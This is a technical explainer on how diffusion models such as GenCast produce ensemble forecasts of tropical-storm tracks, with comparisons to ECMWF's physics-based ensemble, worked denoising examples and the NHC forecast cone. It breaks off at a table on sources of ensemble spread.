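# Ensemble forecasting with diffusion models: how generative weather models represent uncertainty over tropical-storm tracks

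## Why a storm forecast needs many possible tracks

Ensemble weather forecasting produces many forecasts, called members, for the same period instead of one. The members start from slightly different estimates of the present atmosphere and often follow slightly different rules, so the differences between them give a measure of how uncertain the forecast is. For a tropical storm (here meaning a tropical cyclone of any strength, including hurricanes and typhoons), each member yields one possible track, the path of the storm's centre over the coming days.

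Weather services have run ensembles routinely since 1992, and for about three decades they all relied on physics-based models. This approach, called numerical weather prediction (NWP), steps approximate equations of atmospheric motion forward in time on a computer. Ensembles can now also come from diffusion models, the type of generative machine-learning model used in many image generators. A diffusion model turns random noise into a realistic sample by removing the noise in many small steps. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a diffusion model of the same name, built at Google DeepMind, that learned from 40 years of past weather and generates ensembles of global forecasts up to 15 days ahead.

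### What moves a storm

A tropical storm moves mainly with the steering flow, which is the average wind in the lower and middle atmosphere over an area wider than the storm. Over the tropical oceans this flow usually runs westward along the edge of a subtropical high, a large and persistent area of high pressure. Where the high ends, the flow bends towards the pole. A storm that gets far enough from the equator meets the westerly winds of the middle latitudes and turns back east, a turn called recurvature.

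The storm's own circulation adds a smaller push, called beta drift. The effect of the Earth's rotation strengthens with latitude, so air that the storm carries towards the equator on its western side behaves differently from air that it carries towards the pole on its eastern side. This difference creates two weak secondary circulations, and the wind between them moves the storm poleward and westward, typically at one or two metres per second. Beta drift matters most where the steering flow is weak.

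Typhoon Kong-rey, which formed in the north-west Pacific in late September 2018, shows how the surrounding weather steers a storm. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Potential of Learnable Perturbation Ensemble Forecast Model for Tropical Cyclone*, compared its path (west, then north, then north-east towards Korea) with the winds and pressure patterns about five and a half kilometres up. At first the subtropical high drove the typhoon north-westward. By 5 October a deep trough, an elongated region of low pressure, lay over Japan and Korea, and the flow between the trough and the high favoured a turn to the north and then the east. The physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), started a week earlier, lacked that trough. Its winds there ran almost straight from west to east, and it misplaced the turn. This single case, from a paper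 that favours a rival learned system, is weak evidence about which system is better in general, but it shows fairly clearly that a weather system outside the storm caused the track error.

### How a small error becomes a large one

A constant error of one metre per second in the steering wind puts the forecast storm 86 kilometres from the real one after one day and about 430 kilometres away after five. Two effects increase the error further. The wind error itself grows, because small disturbances in the atmosphere draw energy from the larger flow. A misplaced forecast storm also meets different winds from the real one. For example, two forecast storms 50 kilometres apart can lie on either side of a gap in the subtropical high, so that one turns poleward through the gap while the other continues west. A few days later they may be a thousand kilometres apart.

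ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the manual for its Integrated Forecasting System, describes this growth geometrically, in a space with one dimension for each of the roughly one billion numbers that specify the model's atmosphere. The possible true starting states form a ball around the best estimate. Early in the forecast, the ball stretches into an ellipsoid because errors grow much faster in some directions than in others. Later the ellipsoid bends and folds, and the distribution of outcomes no longer resembles a bell curve. Eventually the possible states spread over everything the climate allows, and the forecast is no more useful than a long-term average.

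The record of actual forecasts has the same shape. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central North Pacific, publishes the distance within which two-thirds of its track errors fell over the previous five years. Track error is the distance between the forecast and the observed centre at the same time, and lead time is how far ahead a forecast looks. These figures, from the National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* (2026), cover 2021 to 2025:

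| Lead time | Atlantic | Eastern and central North Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39 nautical miles (72 km) | 37 (69 km) |
| 2 days | 62 (115 km) | 56 (104 km) |
| 3 days | 95 (176 km) | 78 (144 km) |
| 4 days | 134 (248 km) | 106 (196 km) |
| 5 days | 200 (370 km) | 138 (256 km) |

In the Atlantic the second day adds 43 kilometres to the error and the fifth adds 122.

Forecast errors come from both the starting state and the model. Observations are sparse over the oceans and every instrument has its own error, so nobody knows exactly what the atmosphere is doing when a forecast begins. The model's grid is also too coarse for individual thunderstorms, turbulence and cloud droplets, so it replaces them with approximate formulas, or parametrizations. Even a perfect starting state would therefore lead to an imperfect forecast. Early ensembles at ECMWF varied only the starting state, on the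 view that it caused most of the error. Studies at the time supported this view, because disagreements between two weather centres' forecasts usually came from differences in their starting states rather than in their models. ECMWF began to vary the model's physics as well in 1998.

### Building a physics-based ensemble

ECMWF's ensemble, ENS, is the standard against which developers measure learned ensembles. The current version, Cycle 50r1, went into operation on 12 May 2026.

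Construction begins with the analysis, the best gridded estimate of the atmosphere at a given time. Data assimilation produces it by combining new observations with a short earlier forecast, the background. The computation looks for the correction δx to the background that makes the following sum as small as possible:

J(δx) = ½ δxᵀ B⁻¹ δx + ½ (H δx − d)ᵀ R⁻¹ (H δx − d)

Here d is the difference between the observations and the values the background forecast implies for them. H converts a change in the model's variables into a change in the observed quantities. B and R hold the expected errors of the background and the observations. The term with B penalises departures from the background, and the term with R penalises a poor fit to the observations. Both penalties are heavier where the expected error is small. ECMWF's operational version, 4D-Var, works over a 12-hour window and compares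 each observation with the model's state close to the time of measurement.

A single analysis gives only one starting state. To produce a range of starting states, ECMWF runs an ensemble of data assimilations (EDA), which repeats the assimilation 50 times. Each repeat adds random noise to the observations, as large as their expected error, and randomly varies the model's physics. The 50 results are close together where observations are plentiful and agree, and further apart where observations are few, such as over a remote ocean.

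The EDA is too expensive to finish in time for the forecast that needs it, so ECMWF substitutes six-hour forecasts from the previous EDA. Those forecasts lack the latest observations, and ECMWF corrects for this by shifting the whole set towards the new analysis. For member k the starting state, before the further perturbations described below, is

x_k = x_EDA,k + F(x_c − x̄_EDA)

where x_c is the new analysis, x̄_EDA is the average of the EDA forecasts and F is a filter that keeps only features larger than about 250 kilometres.

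The filter was introduced in 2026, in large part because of tropical storms. Without it, the shift could lay the storm from the analysis over a slightly displaced storm from an EDA member. In *Improving mesoscale aspects in the ensemble forecast initial conditions*, Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues examined Cyclone Freddy, which crossed the Indian Ocean in February 2023. Without the filter, about a third of the 50 members began with a badly deformed storm, some with two centres. These deformations appeared in neither the analysis nor the EDA, and they vanished within the first day of the forecast. With the filter, no member had a serious deformation. The cut-off was a compromise, since a filter that kept only much larger features discarded too much of the new analysis and made the ensemble less skilful. The filter improved track forecasts only slightly. The error of the average position did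 not change significantly after the start, while the spread of positions among members rose moderately in the northern summer at lead times up to four days.

If the EDA captured every source of error correctly, ECMWF could stop there. Its experiments indicate that it does not, so it adds perturbations from singular vectors. A singular vector is a pattern of small changes to the starting state, chosen because it grows fastest. Formally, it is the pattern x that maximises

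‖Mx‖² / ‖x‖²

where M carries a small change forward by 48 hours in a simplified, linear version of the model, and the double bars measure size by total energy. The EDA represents errors that have already grown during past assimilation cycles; singular vectors represent those most likely to dominate from about the second day onwards. ECMWF computes the 50 fastest-growing patterns for the part of each hemisphere outside the tropics. It also computes five for each of several regions around active tropical storms. (One chapter of the manual allows up to six such regions, another up to twelve.) For those storm regions the linear model includes condensation and convection, the processes that power a tropical storm. Each member then receives its own random combination of the patterns.

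ECMWF sets the size of these added perturbations by trial, choosing the scaling factor that gives the ensemble adequate spread. The spread of a physics-based ensemble therefore depends partly on tuning, and forecasters can check that tuning only by comparing the ensemble with real outcomes.

The last ingredient is random variation in the model itself. Since November 2024 ECMWF has used a scheme called Stochastically Perturbed Parametrizations (SPP), which varies 27 uncertain elements in the formulas for convection, cloud, radiation, turbulence, surface exchange and the drag of mountains. The variations are smooth in space and time, and each combines a pattern about 1,000 kilometres across that changes over three days with one about 3,000 kilometres across that changes over a month. A member may therefore have somewhat stronger convection than normal over a stretch of ocean for several days,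 enough to alter the large-scale winds.

ECMWF then runs 50 perturbed members and one unperturbed control member, on a grid with a spacing of about 9 kilometres and 137 vertical levels, coupled to an ocean model. The time step is seven and a half minutes, so a 15-day forecast takes 2,880 steps for each member. According to the *Medium Range Ensemble* page of ECMWF's user guide, the ensemble runs four times a day, out to 15 days from midnight and noon Universal Time (UTC) and out to six days from 06 and 18 UTC. A perturbed member is on average slightly less accurate than the control, because the perturbations move it away from the best estimate. The perturbed members are useful as a group, because forecasters can estimate the probability of an event from the share of members that predict it. If 20 of the 50 bring a storm near a given port, the raw forecast probability is 40 per cent.

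Running the ensemble takes a lot of computing power. When ECMWF refined the ensemble's grid from 18 to 9 kilometres in June 2023, the computation required rose eightfold (ECMWF, 2023). Halving the spacing quadruples the number of grid columns, and a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. ECMWF's supercomputer has more than a million processor cores in four clusters. Routine time-critical work, including data assimilation and jobs for member states, uses up to two of those clusters, according to Treiber (2024) in *ECMWF Bologna Data Centre's High-Performance-Computing Facility*. Each midnight or noon cycle produces about 80 terabytes of data.

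According to *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026), there are no published measurements of the energy that operational weather systems, physical or learned, use for their forecasts. The closest figure is for AIFS ENS, a learned ensemble that ECMWF made operational on 1 July 2025. ECMWF (2025) estimated that it produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and with about a thousandth of the energy. This somewhat overstates the learned system's advantage, because its grid is coarser, with 31-kilometre spacing and about a twelfth as many columns, and because it takes its starting states from the physics-based assimilation, which still has to be run. The learned system would probably still use much less energy after correcting for these differences.

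### The data behind learned models

A learned weather model needs a long and consistent record of past weather to train on. A reanalysis provides one by applying a single, fixed assimilation system to decades of past observations. ECMWF's operational analyses are a poor source on their own because they change with every upgrade to the forecasting system, and a network trained on them would learn the effects of those upgrades along with the weather. Most learned weather models train on ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, which gives hourly global fields back to 1940 on a grid of about 31 kilometres. GenCast was trained on the years 1979 to 2018.

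ERA5 is usually released several days after the date it describes, too late to start a real forecast. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) uses runs of the learned model Pangu-Weather started from both ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis, but only the runs from the operational analysis could have been issued as forecasts at the time. A learned model in daily use therefore starts from operational analyses, which differ in detail from the data it mostly trained on. Developers often finish the training with a few years of operational analyses to reduce this mismatch.

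Researchers check a forecast's winds and pressures against ERA5, and its storm positions against the best track, a record of each storm's positions and strengths that forecasters compile afterwards using all the satellite, aircraft and surface reports. The International Best Track Archive for Climate Stewardship (IBTrACS) gathers these records from agencies around the world. ERA5 and IBTrACS can disagree, especially on strength, because ERA5's 31-kilometre grid smooths out the narrow ring of violent wind around a storm's centre.

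The first learned weather models, including FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, were neural networks trained on ERA5 to predict the atmosphere some hours ahead with the smallest average error, typically squared error. To forecast further ahead, they took their own output as input. Each model produced a single forecast from a given starting state. That forecast became more blurred at longer lead times and gave no indication of how far the real weather might depart from it.

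### Ensemble tracks and the forecast cone

The white cone on hurricane news maps shows uncertainty in another form. It looks like the outline of an ensemble, but NHC forecasters draw it around a single official track. At each forecast time they centre a circle on the track, using the two-thirds radius for that lead time from the table above, and the cone encloses the area that the circles sweep out. The radii are the same for every storm in a basin throughout a season. The Atlantic cone for 2026 is about 4 to 8 per cent smaller than in 2025, because the NHC's errors over the latest five years were smaller. The cone covers only the probable path of the storm's centre, and dangerous wind, rain and flooding often reach well outside it.

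The spread of an ensemble depends on the weather of the day, unlike the width of a standard forecast cone. Price and colleagues ran GenCast on Typhoon Hagibis, which reached Japan in October 2019. The tracks covered a wide range of paths in the forecast started seven days before landfall, and a narrow range in the one started a day before. Spread can also differ between two storms at the same lead time. A storm in a steady trade wind may have nearly identical tracks in all members, while one near a gap in the subtropical high may have two separate groups of tracks with almost none between them. A cone cannot show this split, and its centre line may run between the two groups.

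One advantage of the cone is that its probability comes from the measured errors of real forecasts. When 40 per cent of an ensemble's members hit a port, that figure is a reliable probability only if storms arrive in about 40 per cent of such cases.

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) is issuing an experimental forecast cone alongside the operational one during the 2026 season. The *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic* (2026) replaces the circles with ellipses, so that errors in a storm's speed along its track and errors in its direction can have different sizes. The axes use the 90th percentile of each kind of error, and the storm's centre should stay within each ellipse about nine times in ten. Like the circles, the ellipses come from the previous five years of forecasts and do not reflect how predictable the current storm is.

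## How a diffusion model draws one possible next state

The blur in the first learned forecasts comes from the error measure that those networks trained on. Suppose a storm is heading for a gap in the subtropical high. At some later hour it will be either 200 kilometres to the right of its present heading or 200 kilometres to the left, with equal probability. In units of 200 kilometres, its position will be +1 or −1. A forecast that consists of a single number m then has an average squared error of

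½(m − 1)² + ½(m + 1)² = m² + 1

which is smallest at m = 0. A forecast of +1 is exactly right half the time, yet its average error is 2, twice that of the forecast in the middle. Training on squared error therefore pushes a network towards the average of the possible futures, which here is a place the storm will not visit.

A weather network predicts pressure and wind at every grid point, and the averaging happens point by point. If two possible futures each have a pressure dip of 60 hectopascals (hPa) in a different place, the average field has two dips of about 30 hPa. With many possible positions, it has one wide, shallow dip. In the two-future case, the wind midway between the dips blows hard one way in one future and hard the opposite way in the other, so its average is close to zero. Price and colleagues found this effect in the single-forecast model GraphCast. Its east-west and north-south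 wind components had little bias, but the wind speeds computed from them were clearly too low, especially at long lead times.

The network in a diffusion model is also trained on squared error. The model avoids the blur by running that network many times for each forecast step, with each run averaging over a narrower range of futures than the one before.

### Two possible tracks

The storm with two futures is simple enough to work through by hand. Take the true position x, which is +1 or −1, and add random noise to it:

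z = x + σn

Here n is a draw from the standard bell curve and σ is the noise level. The denoiser D(z; σ) is the estimate of x, given z and σ, that has the smallest average squared error. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, the framework that GenCast follows, derived the ideal denoiser for any finite set of examples. It is a weighted average of the examples, and each one's weight is the probability density of reaching z by adding noise to it. For the two equally likely positions this gives

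D(z; σ) = (e^(z/σ²) − e^(−z/σ²)) / (e^(z/σ²) + e^(−z/σ²)) = tanh(z/σ²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 through 0 to +1. At σ = 80 the noise is much larger than the signal, and the estimate for z = 40 is 0.006, nearly the same as the blurred answer. At σ = 0.1 the estimate is almost exactly +1 or −1 unless z is very close to zero.

To generate a position, the model starts from pure noise at a high σ and follows an equation down to σ = 0:

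dz/dσ = (z − D(z; σ)) / σ

The equation comes from the score, the slope of the logarithm of the probability density, which points towards more probable values. Karras and colleagues show that the score equals (D − z)/σ², so it can be calculated directly from the denoiser's output. They also show that if a value starts as a correct sample at one noise level and follows this equation, it is a correct sample at every lower level. Lowering σ by a small fraction moves z by the same fraction of the way towards D.

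The table follows two draws. Both start at σ = 80, where typical starting values lie between −80 and +80.

| Noise level σ | Draw A: z | Draw A: estimate D | Draw B: z | Draw B: estimate D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 0.006 | 4 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 5.02 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
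| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At first z shrinks along with σ, because the estimate is close to zero. Near the centre the estimate is about z/σ², which is closer to zero than z while σ is above 1 and farther from zero once σ falls below 1, so z moves inwards and then outwards. Draw B is only 16 kilometres right of centre when σ reaches 1, but it still ends 200 kilometres to the right. Starting values of −40 and −4 give mirror images of these paths and end at −1. Paths cannot cross, so the sign of the starting noise determines the side, and half of all draws end on each side. Only a start at exactly zero, which has probability zero, would end in between.

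The change at σ = 1 closely resembles what happens when a magnet cools. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) shows that the resting points in this two-value case satisfy the same equation as a simple model of a magnet, which has no preferred direction when hot and settles into one of two when it cools. The noise level at which the split occurs grows with the distance between the outcomes. With positions at +2 and −2, the split would occur at σ = 2, so large differences between possible futures separate earlier in the denoising than small ones. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) extends the analysis to many examples, where the resting points form a tree and each fork roughly separates two groups of data.

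Some samplers also add fresh noise during denoising, so the starting value matters less. Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analysed the same pair of outcomes with such a sampler. The noise added close to the critical level selects the outcome. Noise added earlier has almost no effect, because the equation pulls z back to the centre, and noise added later cannot push z across to the other side. Their experiments with trained image models fit this account, since skipping the early part of the denoising reduced quality only a little up to a threshold, beyond which quality fell sharply.

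### Uneven odds

Now let the storm go right with a probability of 70 per cent. The ideal denoiser becomes

D(z; σ) = tanh(z/σ² + ½ ln(0.7/0.3)) = tanh(z/σ² + 0.42)

At high noise the estimate is now 0.4, or 80 kilometres to the right, which is the average of the two outcomes at these odds. The starting values still keep their order as the noise decreases, so the lowest 30 per cent end at −1 and the rest at +1. At σ = 80 the dividing line is about −41.6. A draw that starts at −40 now ends on the right, whereas it ended on the left when the odds were even.

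The starting noise is centred at 0, while the noisy data would be centred at 0.4. Because of this small mismatch, 69.8 per cent of draws end on the right instead of 70. The error would be larger if the sampler started from a lower noise level, which is one reason to start at a σ far above the scale of the data.

The 70 per cent probability appears only in the proportion of draws that end on each side. No step outputs it as a number, so a single draw looks like an ordinary, definite forecast.

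### What GenCast samples

GenCast applies this procedure to about 87 million numbers at once. Its state X has 84 fields on a grid of 720 by 1,440 points, spaced 0.25 degrees apart (about 28 kilometres at the equator). Six fields describe the surface: temperature at two metres, the two wind components at ten metres, sea-level pressure, sea surface temperature and precipitation. The other 78 fields give temperature, humidity, the height of the pressure level and three components of wind at each of 13 pressure levels, from 1,000 hPa near the ground to 50 hPa in the stratosphere.

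The aim is to sample the next state from its distribution given the two states before it:

p(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂)

Consecutive states are 12 hours apart. In the storm example, the two past states play the role of whatever made the odds 50/50 or 70/30. One past state would be enough if it described the atmosphere completely, but 84 fields on a 28-kilometre grid leave a lot out. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) report in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the final account of GenCast, that two states work better than one.

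GenCast generates the change from the latest state, scaled so that each field at each level has unit variance:

Xₜ = Xₜ₋₁ + S Zₜ

Z is the scaled 12-hour change in the weather, and S converts it back to physical units. A noise level of σ = 1 therefore means noise about as large as a typical 12-hour change. For precipitation alone, GenCast generates the value directly, without adding the previous value.

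The model's 12-hour step follows from how its training data were produced. ERA5 assimilates observations in 12-hour windows (from 21 to 09 UTC and from 09 to 21 UTC). Two ERA5 states in the same window are based on the same observations, so they differ less than two states from neighbouring windows do. A model with a six-hour step would learn a mixture of small and large changes caused by the assimilation schedule. With a 12-hour step, the target state is always in the next window.

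On a latitude-longitude grid, points are closer together near the poles, so independent noise at each point would contain too much fine detail there. GenCast instead draws its noise as a random mixture of wave patterns on the sphere. All wavelengths that the grid can represent have the same expected strength, and the noise has the same statistics in every place and direction. Price and colleagues found that independent grid noise also worked, but the spherical noise gave a small, consistent improvement.

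### The denoiser

GenCast's denoiser wraps a neural network f in a fixed formula from Karras and colleagues:

D(Z; Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂, σ) = c_skip · Z + c_out · f(c_in · Z; Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ₋₂, c_noise)

For data of unit variance the factors are

c_skip = 1/(σ² + 1), c_out = σ/√(σ² + 1), c_in = 1/√(σ² + 1), c_noise = ¼ ln σ

The factor c_in keeps the network's input at the same scale at every noise level, while c_skip and c_out set how much of the estimate comes from the network. At σ = 80, c_skip is 0.00016 and c_out is almost 1, so the estimate comes nearly entirely from the network. At σ = 0.03, c_skip is 0.999 and c_out is 0.03, so the noisy input passes through almost unchanged and the network adds a small correction. Many earlier diffusion models trained the network to predict the noise at every level, so at high noise any error in its output was multiplied by a large σ.

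The network has an encoder, a processor and a decoder. The encoder moves the noisy change and the two past states from the latitude-longitude grid to a mesh that covers the globe evenly. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, and six rounds of splitting every triangle into four produce about 41,000 nodes, spaced about 120 kilometres apart. The processor works on the mesh, and the decoder returns the result to the grid. The encoder and decoder follow the design in *GraphCast* (2022).

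The processor is a graph transformer with 16 layers. In each layer, every node combines information from all nodes within 32 steps along the mesh, up to nearly 4,000 kilometres away, and weights it according to what the nodes contain. A distant trough or subtropical high can therefore influence a storm's forecast within a single layer. The noise level enters every layer as a short code that adjusts the scale and offset of the layer's values, so one network handles all noise levels.

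### Training

Each training example starts with three consecutive ERA5 states. Training computes the true scaled change Z from them, picks a noise level, adds noise ε of that size and compares the denoiser's output Y with Z. The loss is

L = Σₜ E[ λ(σ) · 1/(|G||J|) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ aᵢ (Yᵢⱼ − Zᵢⱼ)² ]

The index i runs over the grid points G and j over the 84 fields J, and E is the average over random noise and noise levels. The factor aᵢ is the area of the grid cell, so that the crowded polar points do not dominate. The factor wⱼ sets the importance of each field and follows GraphCast, with a weight of 0.1 for the added field of sea surface temperature. The last factor,

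λ(σ) = (σ² + 1)/σ²

balances the noise levels. With little noise the denoiser's errors are tiny in absolute terms, and λ makes up for this by rising to about 1,100 at σ = 0.03, compared with 1 at σ = 80.

Training noise levels range from 88 down to 0.02 and follow the same spacing as the levels used in sampling. Half of them are below about 4.4. Karras and colleagues had instead proposed doing most of the training at intermediate noise levels. Price and colleagues report that their own changes to the framework improved the weather forecasts.

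Training had two stages. The developers first averaged ERA5 down to a one-degree grid and trained the network with a coarser mesh for two million steps, which took a little over three and a half days on 32 of Google's TPUv5 chips. They then trained the same network on the quarter-degree grid for 64,000 more steps, which took just under a day and a half. The weights carry over because the network applies the same operations at every node, regardless of the number of nodes. Each mesh node now received 16 times as many messages from the finer grid, so the developers divided the sum of those messages by 16.

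The first stage used 64 million training examples, 32 per step. Forty years of six-hourly states contain only about 58,000 starting times, so the network trained on each one roughly a thousand times, with different noise each time. The developers chose the design using data up to 2017 and checked it on 2018. They then fixed all their choices, retrained with 2018 included, and kept 2019 for the test.

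GenCast was trained only to draw the next 12 hours, never with its own output as input, and it makes a long forecast by chaining these draws together. GraphCast, however, finished its training on sequences of 12 six-hour steps in which it received its own predictions as input, which encourages it to hedge over three days of uncertainty.

Weather models can also use flow matching, a more recent variant of diffusion. *ArchesWeatherGen* describes one such model, which took about a twentieth of GenCast's computation to train, partly because its grid is coarser, with a spacing of 1.5 degrees.

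### From noise to a weather state

To draw one state, GenCast follows the equation for dz/dσ through 20 noise levels and then to zero. The levels are

σᵢ = (80^(1/ρ) + (i/19)(0.03^(1/ρ) − 80^(1/ρ)))^ρ, with ρ = 7 and i = 0, 1, …, 19

Some of the resulting values are:

| i | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σᵢ | 80 | 62.1 | 20.3 | 3.7 | 1.04 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

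The steps are long at high noise and very short at the end. Karras and colleagues used the same two-outcome example to explain why this is efficient. The paths are almost straight at high noise, where they all head toward the average, and at low noise, where each heads toward its own outcome. They bend only in a narrow range between. Setting ρ = 3 would spread the numerical error evenly over the steps, but values between 5 and 10 gave better images, which suggests that errors near the end do the most harm.

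The simplest way to take a step from σ to a lower level σ′ uses one estimate from the denoiser:

z′ = (σ′/σ) z + (1 − σ′/σ) D(z; σ)

A step based on a single denoiser estimate treats the path as a straight line. GenCast uses a second-order solver from the family in *DPM-Solver++* (2022). It runs the denoiser once, moves part of the way, runs the denoiser again at that intermediate noise level, and uses the new estimate for the whole step. In the storm example, draw A has z = 1.131 at σ = 2, and the exact path reaches 0.796 at σ = 1. A single-estimate step gives 0.703, an error of 19 kilometres, while the two-estimate step gives 0.772, an error of 5 kilometres. For one demanding kind of image generation, solvers of this family needed 15 to 20 steps, compared with 100 to 250 for the usual first-order method.

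GenCast runs its network 39 times for every 12 hours of forecast. Each of its 20 steps uses two network evaluations, except the last, from σ = 0.03 to zero, which needs only one because with σ′ = 0 the formula above returns the denoiser's estimate itself. One-pass generators such as the model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) avoid these repeated evaluations.

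GenCast also adds noise during sampling, a technique that Karras and colleagues call churn. At each of the first 14 noise levels, those above σ = 0.75, the sampler raises σ by 12.5 per cent before stepping down to the next level. At i = 10, for example, σ rises from 3.7 to 4.1 and then falls to 2.5. The new noise replaces some of the old, and the denoiser then corrects part of the error from earlier steps.

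Karras and colleagues found that too much churn gradually removes detail, probably because a network trained on squared error tends to remove slightly too much noise. They compensate by making the added noise slightly stronger than the theory requires, and GenCast does the same with a factor of 1.05. These settings come from trial and error. In the image experiments, churn improved results on a large and varied set of photographs but worsened them on a smaller set once the network was well trained, so there is no general rule for how much a weather model needs.

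### How sharp the samples are

A power spectrum gives a numerical test for blur by measuring the strength of a field's variations at each wavelength. A blurred field has normal strength at long wavelengths and too little at short ones.

Price and colleagues computed spectra of humidity about three kilometres up in forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, valid a few hours before it reached Japan. Individual GenCast samples closely matched the ERA5 spectrum in forecasts made one day and 15 days ahead. The average of 50 samples had too little power at short wavelengths, especially at 15 days, when the samples differed more. GraphCast's forecast lost about as much power as the average did. The paper's supplement shows the same pattern for ten combinations of field and level, including this one.

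GraphCast differs from GenCast in several ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that diffusion causes the sharpness. For a better control, the 2024 version of the study trained GenCast's network without its noise inputs to predict the next 12 hours with the smallest squared error. This model's forecasts were equally blurry at one day and at 15 days, while GenCast's samples stayed sharp. The architecture and data were the same, so the difference comes from how the two models train and sample. *HRRRCast* (2025) reports a similar contrast in a regional model. Its single-forecast versions lost fine detail in simulated radar images within hours, while the diffusion version of the same network stayed much closer to the analyses it had trained on.

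Independent tests mostly support this. In *MAUSAM* (2025), a study of the South Asian monsoon, GenCast closely matched ERA5's spectra of wind energy at all scales and lead times, though it built up some power near the grid scale in the middle and lower atmosphere. Almost all the other learned models had too little energy over part of the range. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) averaged global spectra of sea-level pressure and surface wind over forecasts of many tropical storms. For 2021 to 2023, GenCast had slightly less small-scale energy than ERA5.

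Matching ERA5 is a limited achievement, however, because ERA5 is rather smooth. The same study found that in 2025 the analyses ECMWF uses to start its high-resolution forecast had much more small-scale energy than ERA5. The operational version of GenCast stayed close to these sharper analyses that year, with slightly less small-scale energy for wind. A diffusion model's forecasts are thus about as sharp as the data it learned from.

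A spectrum also does not record where the waves are, so shuffling the positions of all the waves in a weather map would destroy every storm but leave the spectrum unchanged. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) therefore examines how energy moves between scales as well as how much each scale holds. GenCast's wind energy fell with decreasing wavelength at the expected rate, as in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But GenCast and two other learned ensembles did not reproduce realistic transfers of energy between large and small scales. In the real atmosphere, such transfers are one way a small error grows until it displaces a whole storm. GenCast learns 12-hour outcomes directly, so it could still produce the right range of tracks without these transfers, but its spectra cannot show whether it does.

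## From single steps to a 15-day ensemble

A storm track needs a sequence of weather states. GenCast produces one by rollout, feeding each sampled state back in as input for the next step. A 15-day forecast has 30 steps of 12 hours, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(X₁, …, X₃₀ | X₀, X₋₁) = p(X₁ | X₀, X₋₁) · p(X₂ | X₁, X₀) · … · p(X₃₀ | X₂₉, X₂₈)

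X₀ and X₋₁ are the estimated states at the starting time and 12 hours earlier. The model draws X₁ from the first factor, then uses X₁ and X₀ to draw X₂, and so on, with new random noise for every draw. At 39 network evaluations per step, one member takes 1,170 evaluations and an ensemble of 50 takes 58,500. Price and colleagues report about eight minutes per member on one TPUv5 chip. The members do not depend on each other, so 50 chips can produce all of them in about eight minutes.

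Because each step depends on the ones before it, a track is continuous. Suppose that in one member the storm with two possible futures has moved 200 kilometres to the right by Tuesday. The model draws Wednesday's weather given Tuesday's, so the storm continues from there. A model that drew each day separately could have the correct odds for both days, but in half of its members the storm would jump from one side to the other overnight. Scores calculated separately for each day would not reveal these jumps.

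*Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) found a related fault in a generative model trained on reanalysis data to predict weekly coastal sea level. The model had skill for individual values but misrepresented how they vary together. A physics-based ensemble did not have this problem, but a single-forecast learned model with the same starting conditions did.

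### Why the rollout stays stable

GenCast was trained only on single steps, but a 15-day forecast requires 30 of them in sequence. Small faults in one output can make the next input unlike anything in the training data. Blurred forecasts have this problem from the start. GenCast's samples are about as sharp as ERA5, so the second step receives the kind of input on which the network was trained. Price and colleagues also take the stability of the 15-day forecasts as a sign that the samples are realistic.

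The 12-hour step, which matches ERA5's assimilation windows, also helps because the model has to use its own output half as often as with a six-hour step.

Probability theory gives a more exact account of how errors build up. Let p be the true distribution of 15-day sequences and q the model's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far q is from p and is zero only if they are identical. It obeys the identity

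D(p ‖ q) = Σₜ E[ D( p(Xₜ | past) ‖ q(Xₜ | past) ) ]

where E is the average over real past sequences. In this measure, the errors of the single steps add up over the rollout and do not multiply. A model with accurate single steps therefore has an accurate distribution of sequences, without any training on sequences. The identity does not guarantee a good forecast in practice, because a state has 87 million numbers and small mismatches in many of them can add up to a large total.

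Tests of stability beyond 15 days are limited. *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found that a smaller version of GenCast with a one-degree grid was stable. It left out the full version because forecast errors grew faster in the adapted code than in the published results, which may have been due to a fault in the adaptation.

Training on longer sequences can reduce an ensemble's spread too much. *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched-Grid* (2025) lengthened the training rollouts of a learned ensemble from 6 to 36 hours. The error of the ensemble average kept falling, but in some cases the spread fell faster, which left the forecasts overconfident. Single-step training avoids this cause of overconfidence.

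### Two sources of spread

Members can differ because they start from different states or because the sampling uses different noise. A simple model shows how the two combine. Let v₀ be the variance of the error in the starting state. Each 12-hour step multiplies the existing error by a factor a and adds a new random error with variance q:

vₙ = a² vₙ₋₁ + q

After n steps the variance is

vₙ = a²ⁿ v₀ + q (a²ⁿ − 1)/(a² − 1)

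Suppose errors double every two days, so that a² = √2, and the starting error is as large as the error added in one step (v₀ = q). The table gives the spread in units of √q. The top row is the correct spread for this invented atmosphere.

| Source of differences between members | Spread after 12 hours | Spread after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
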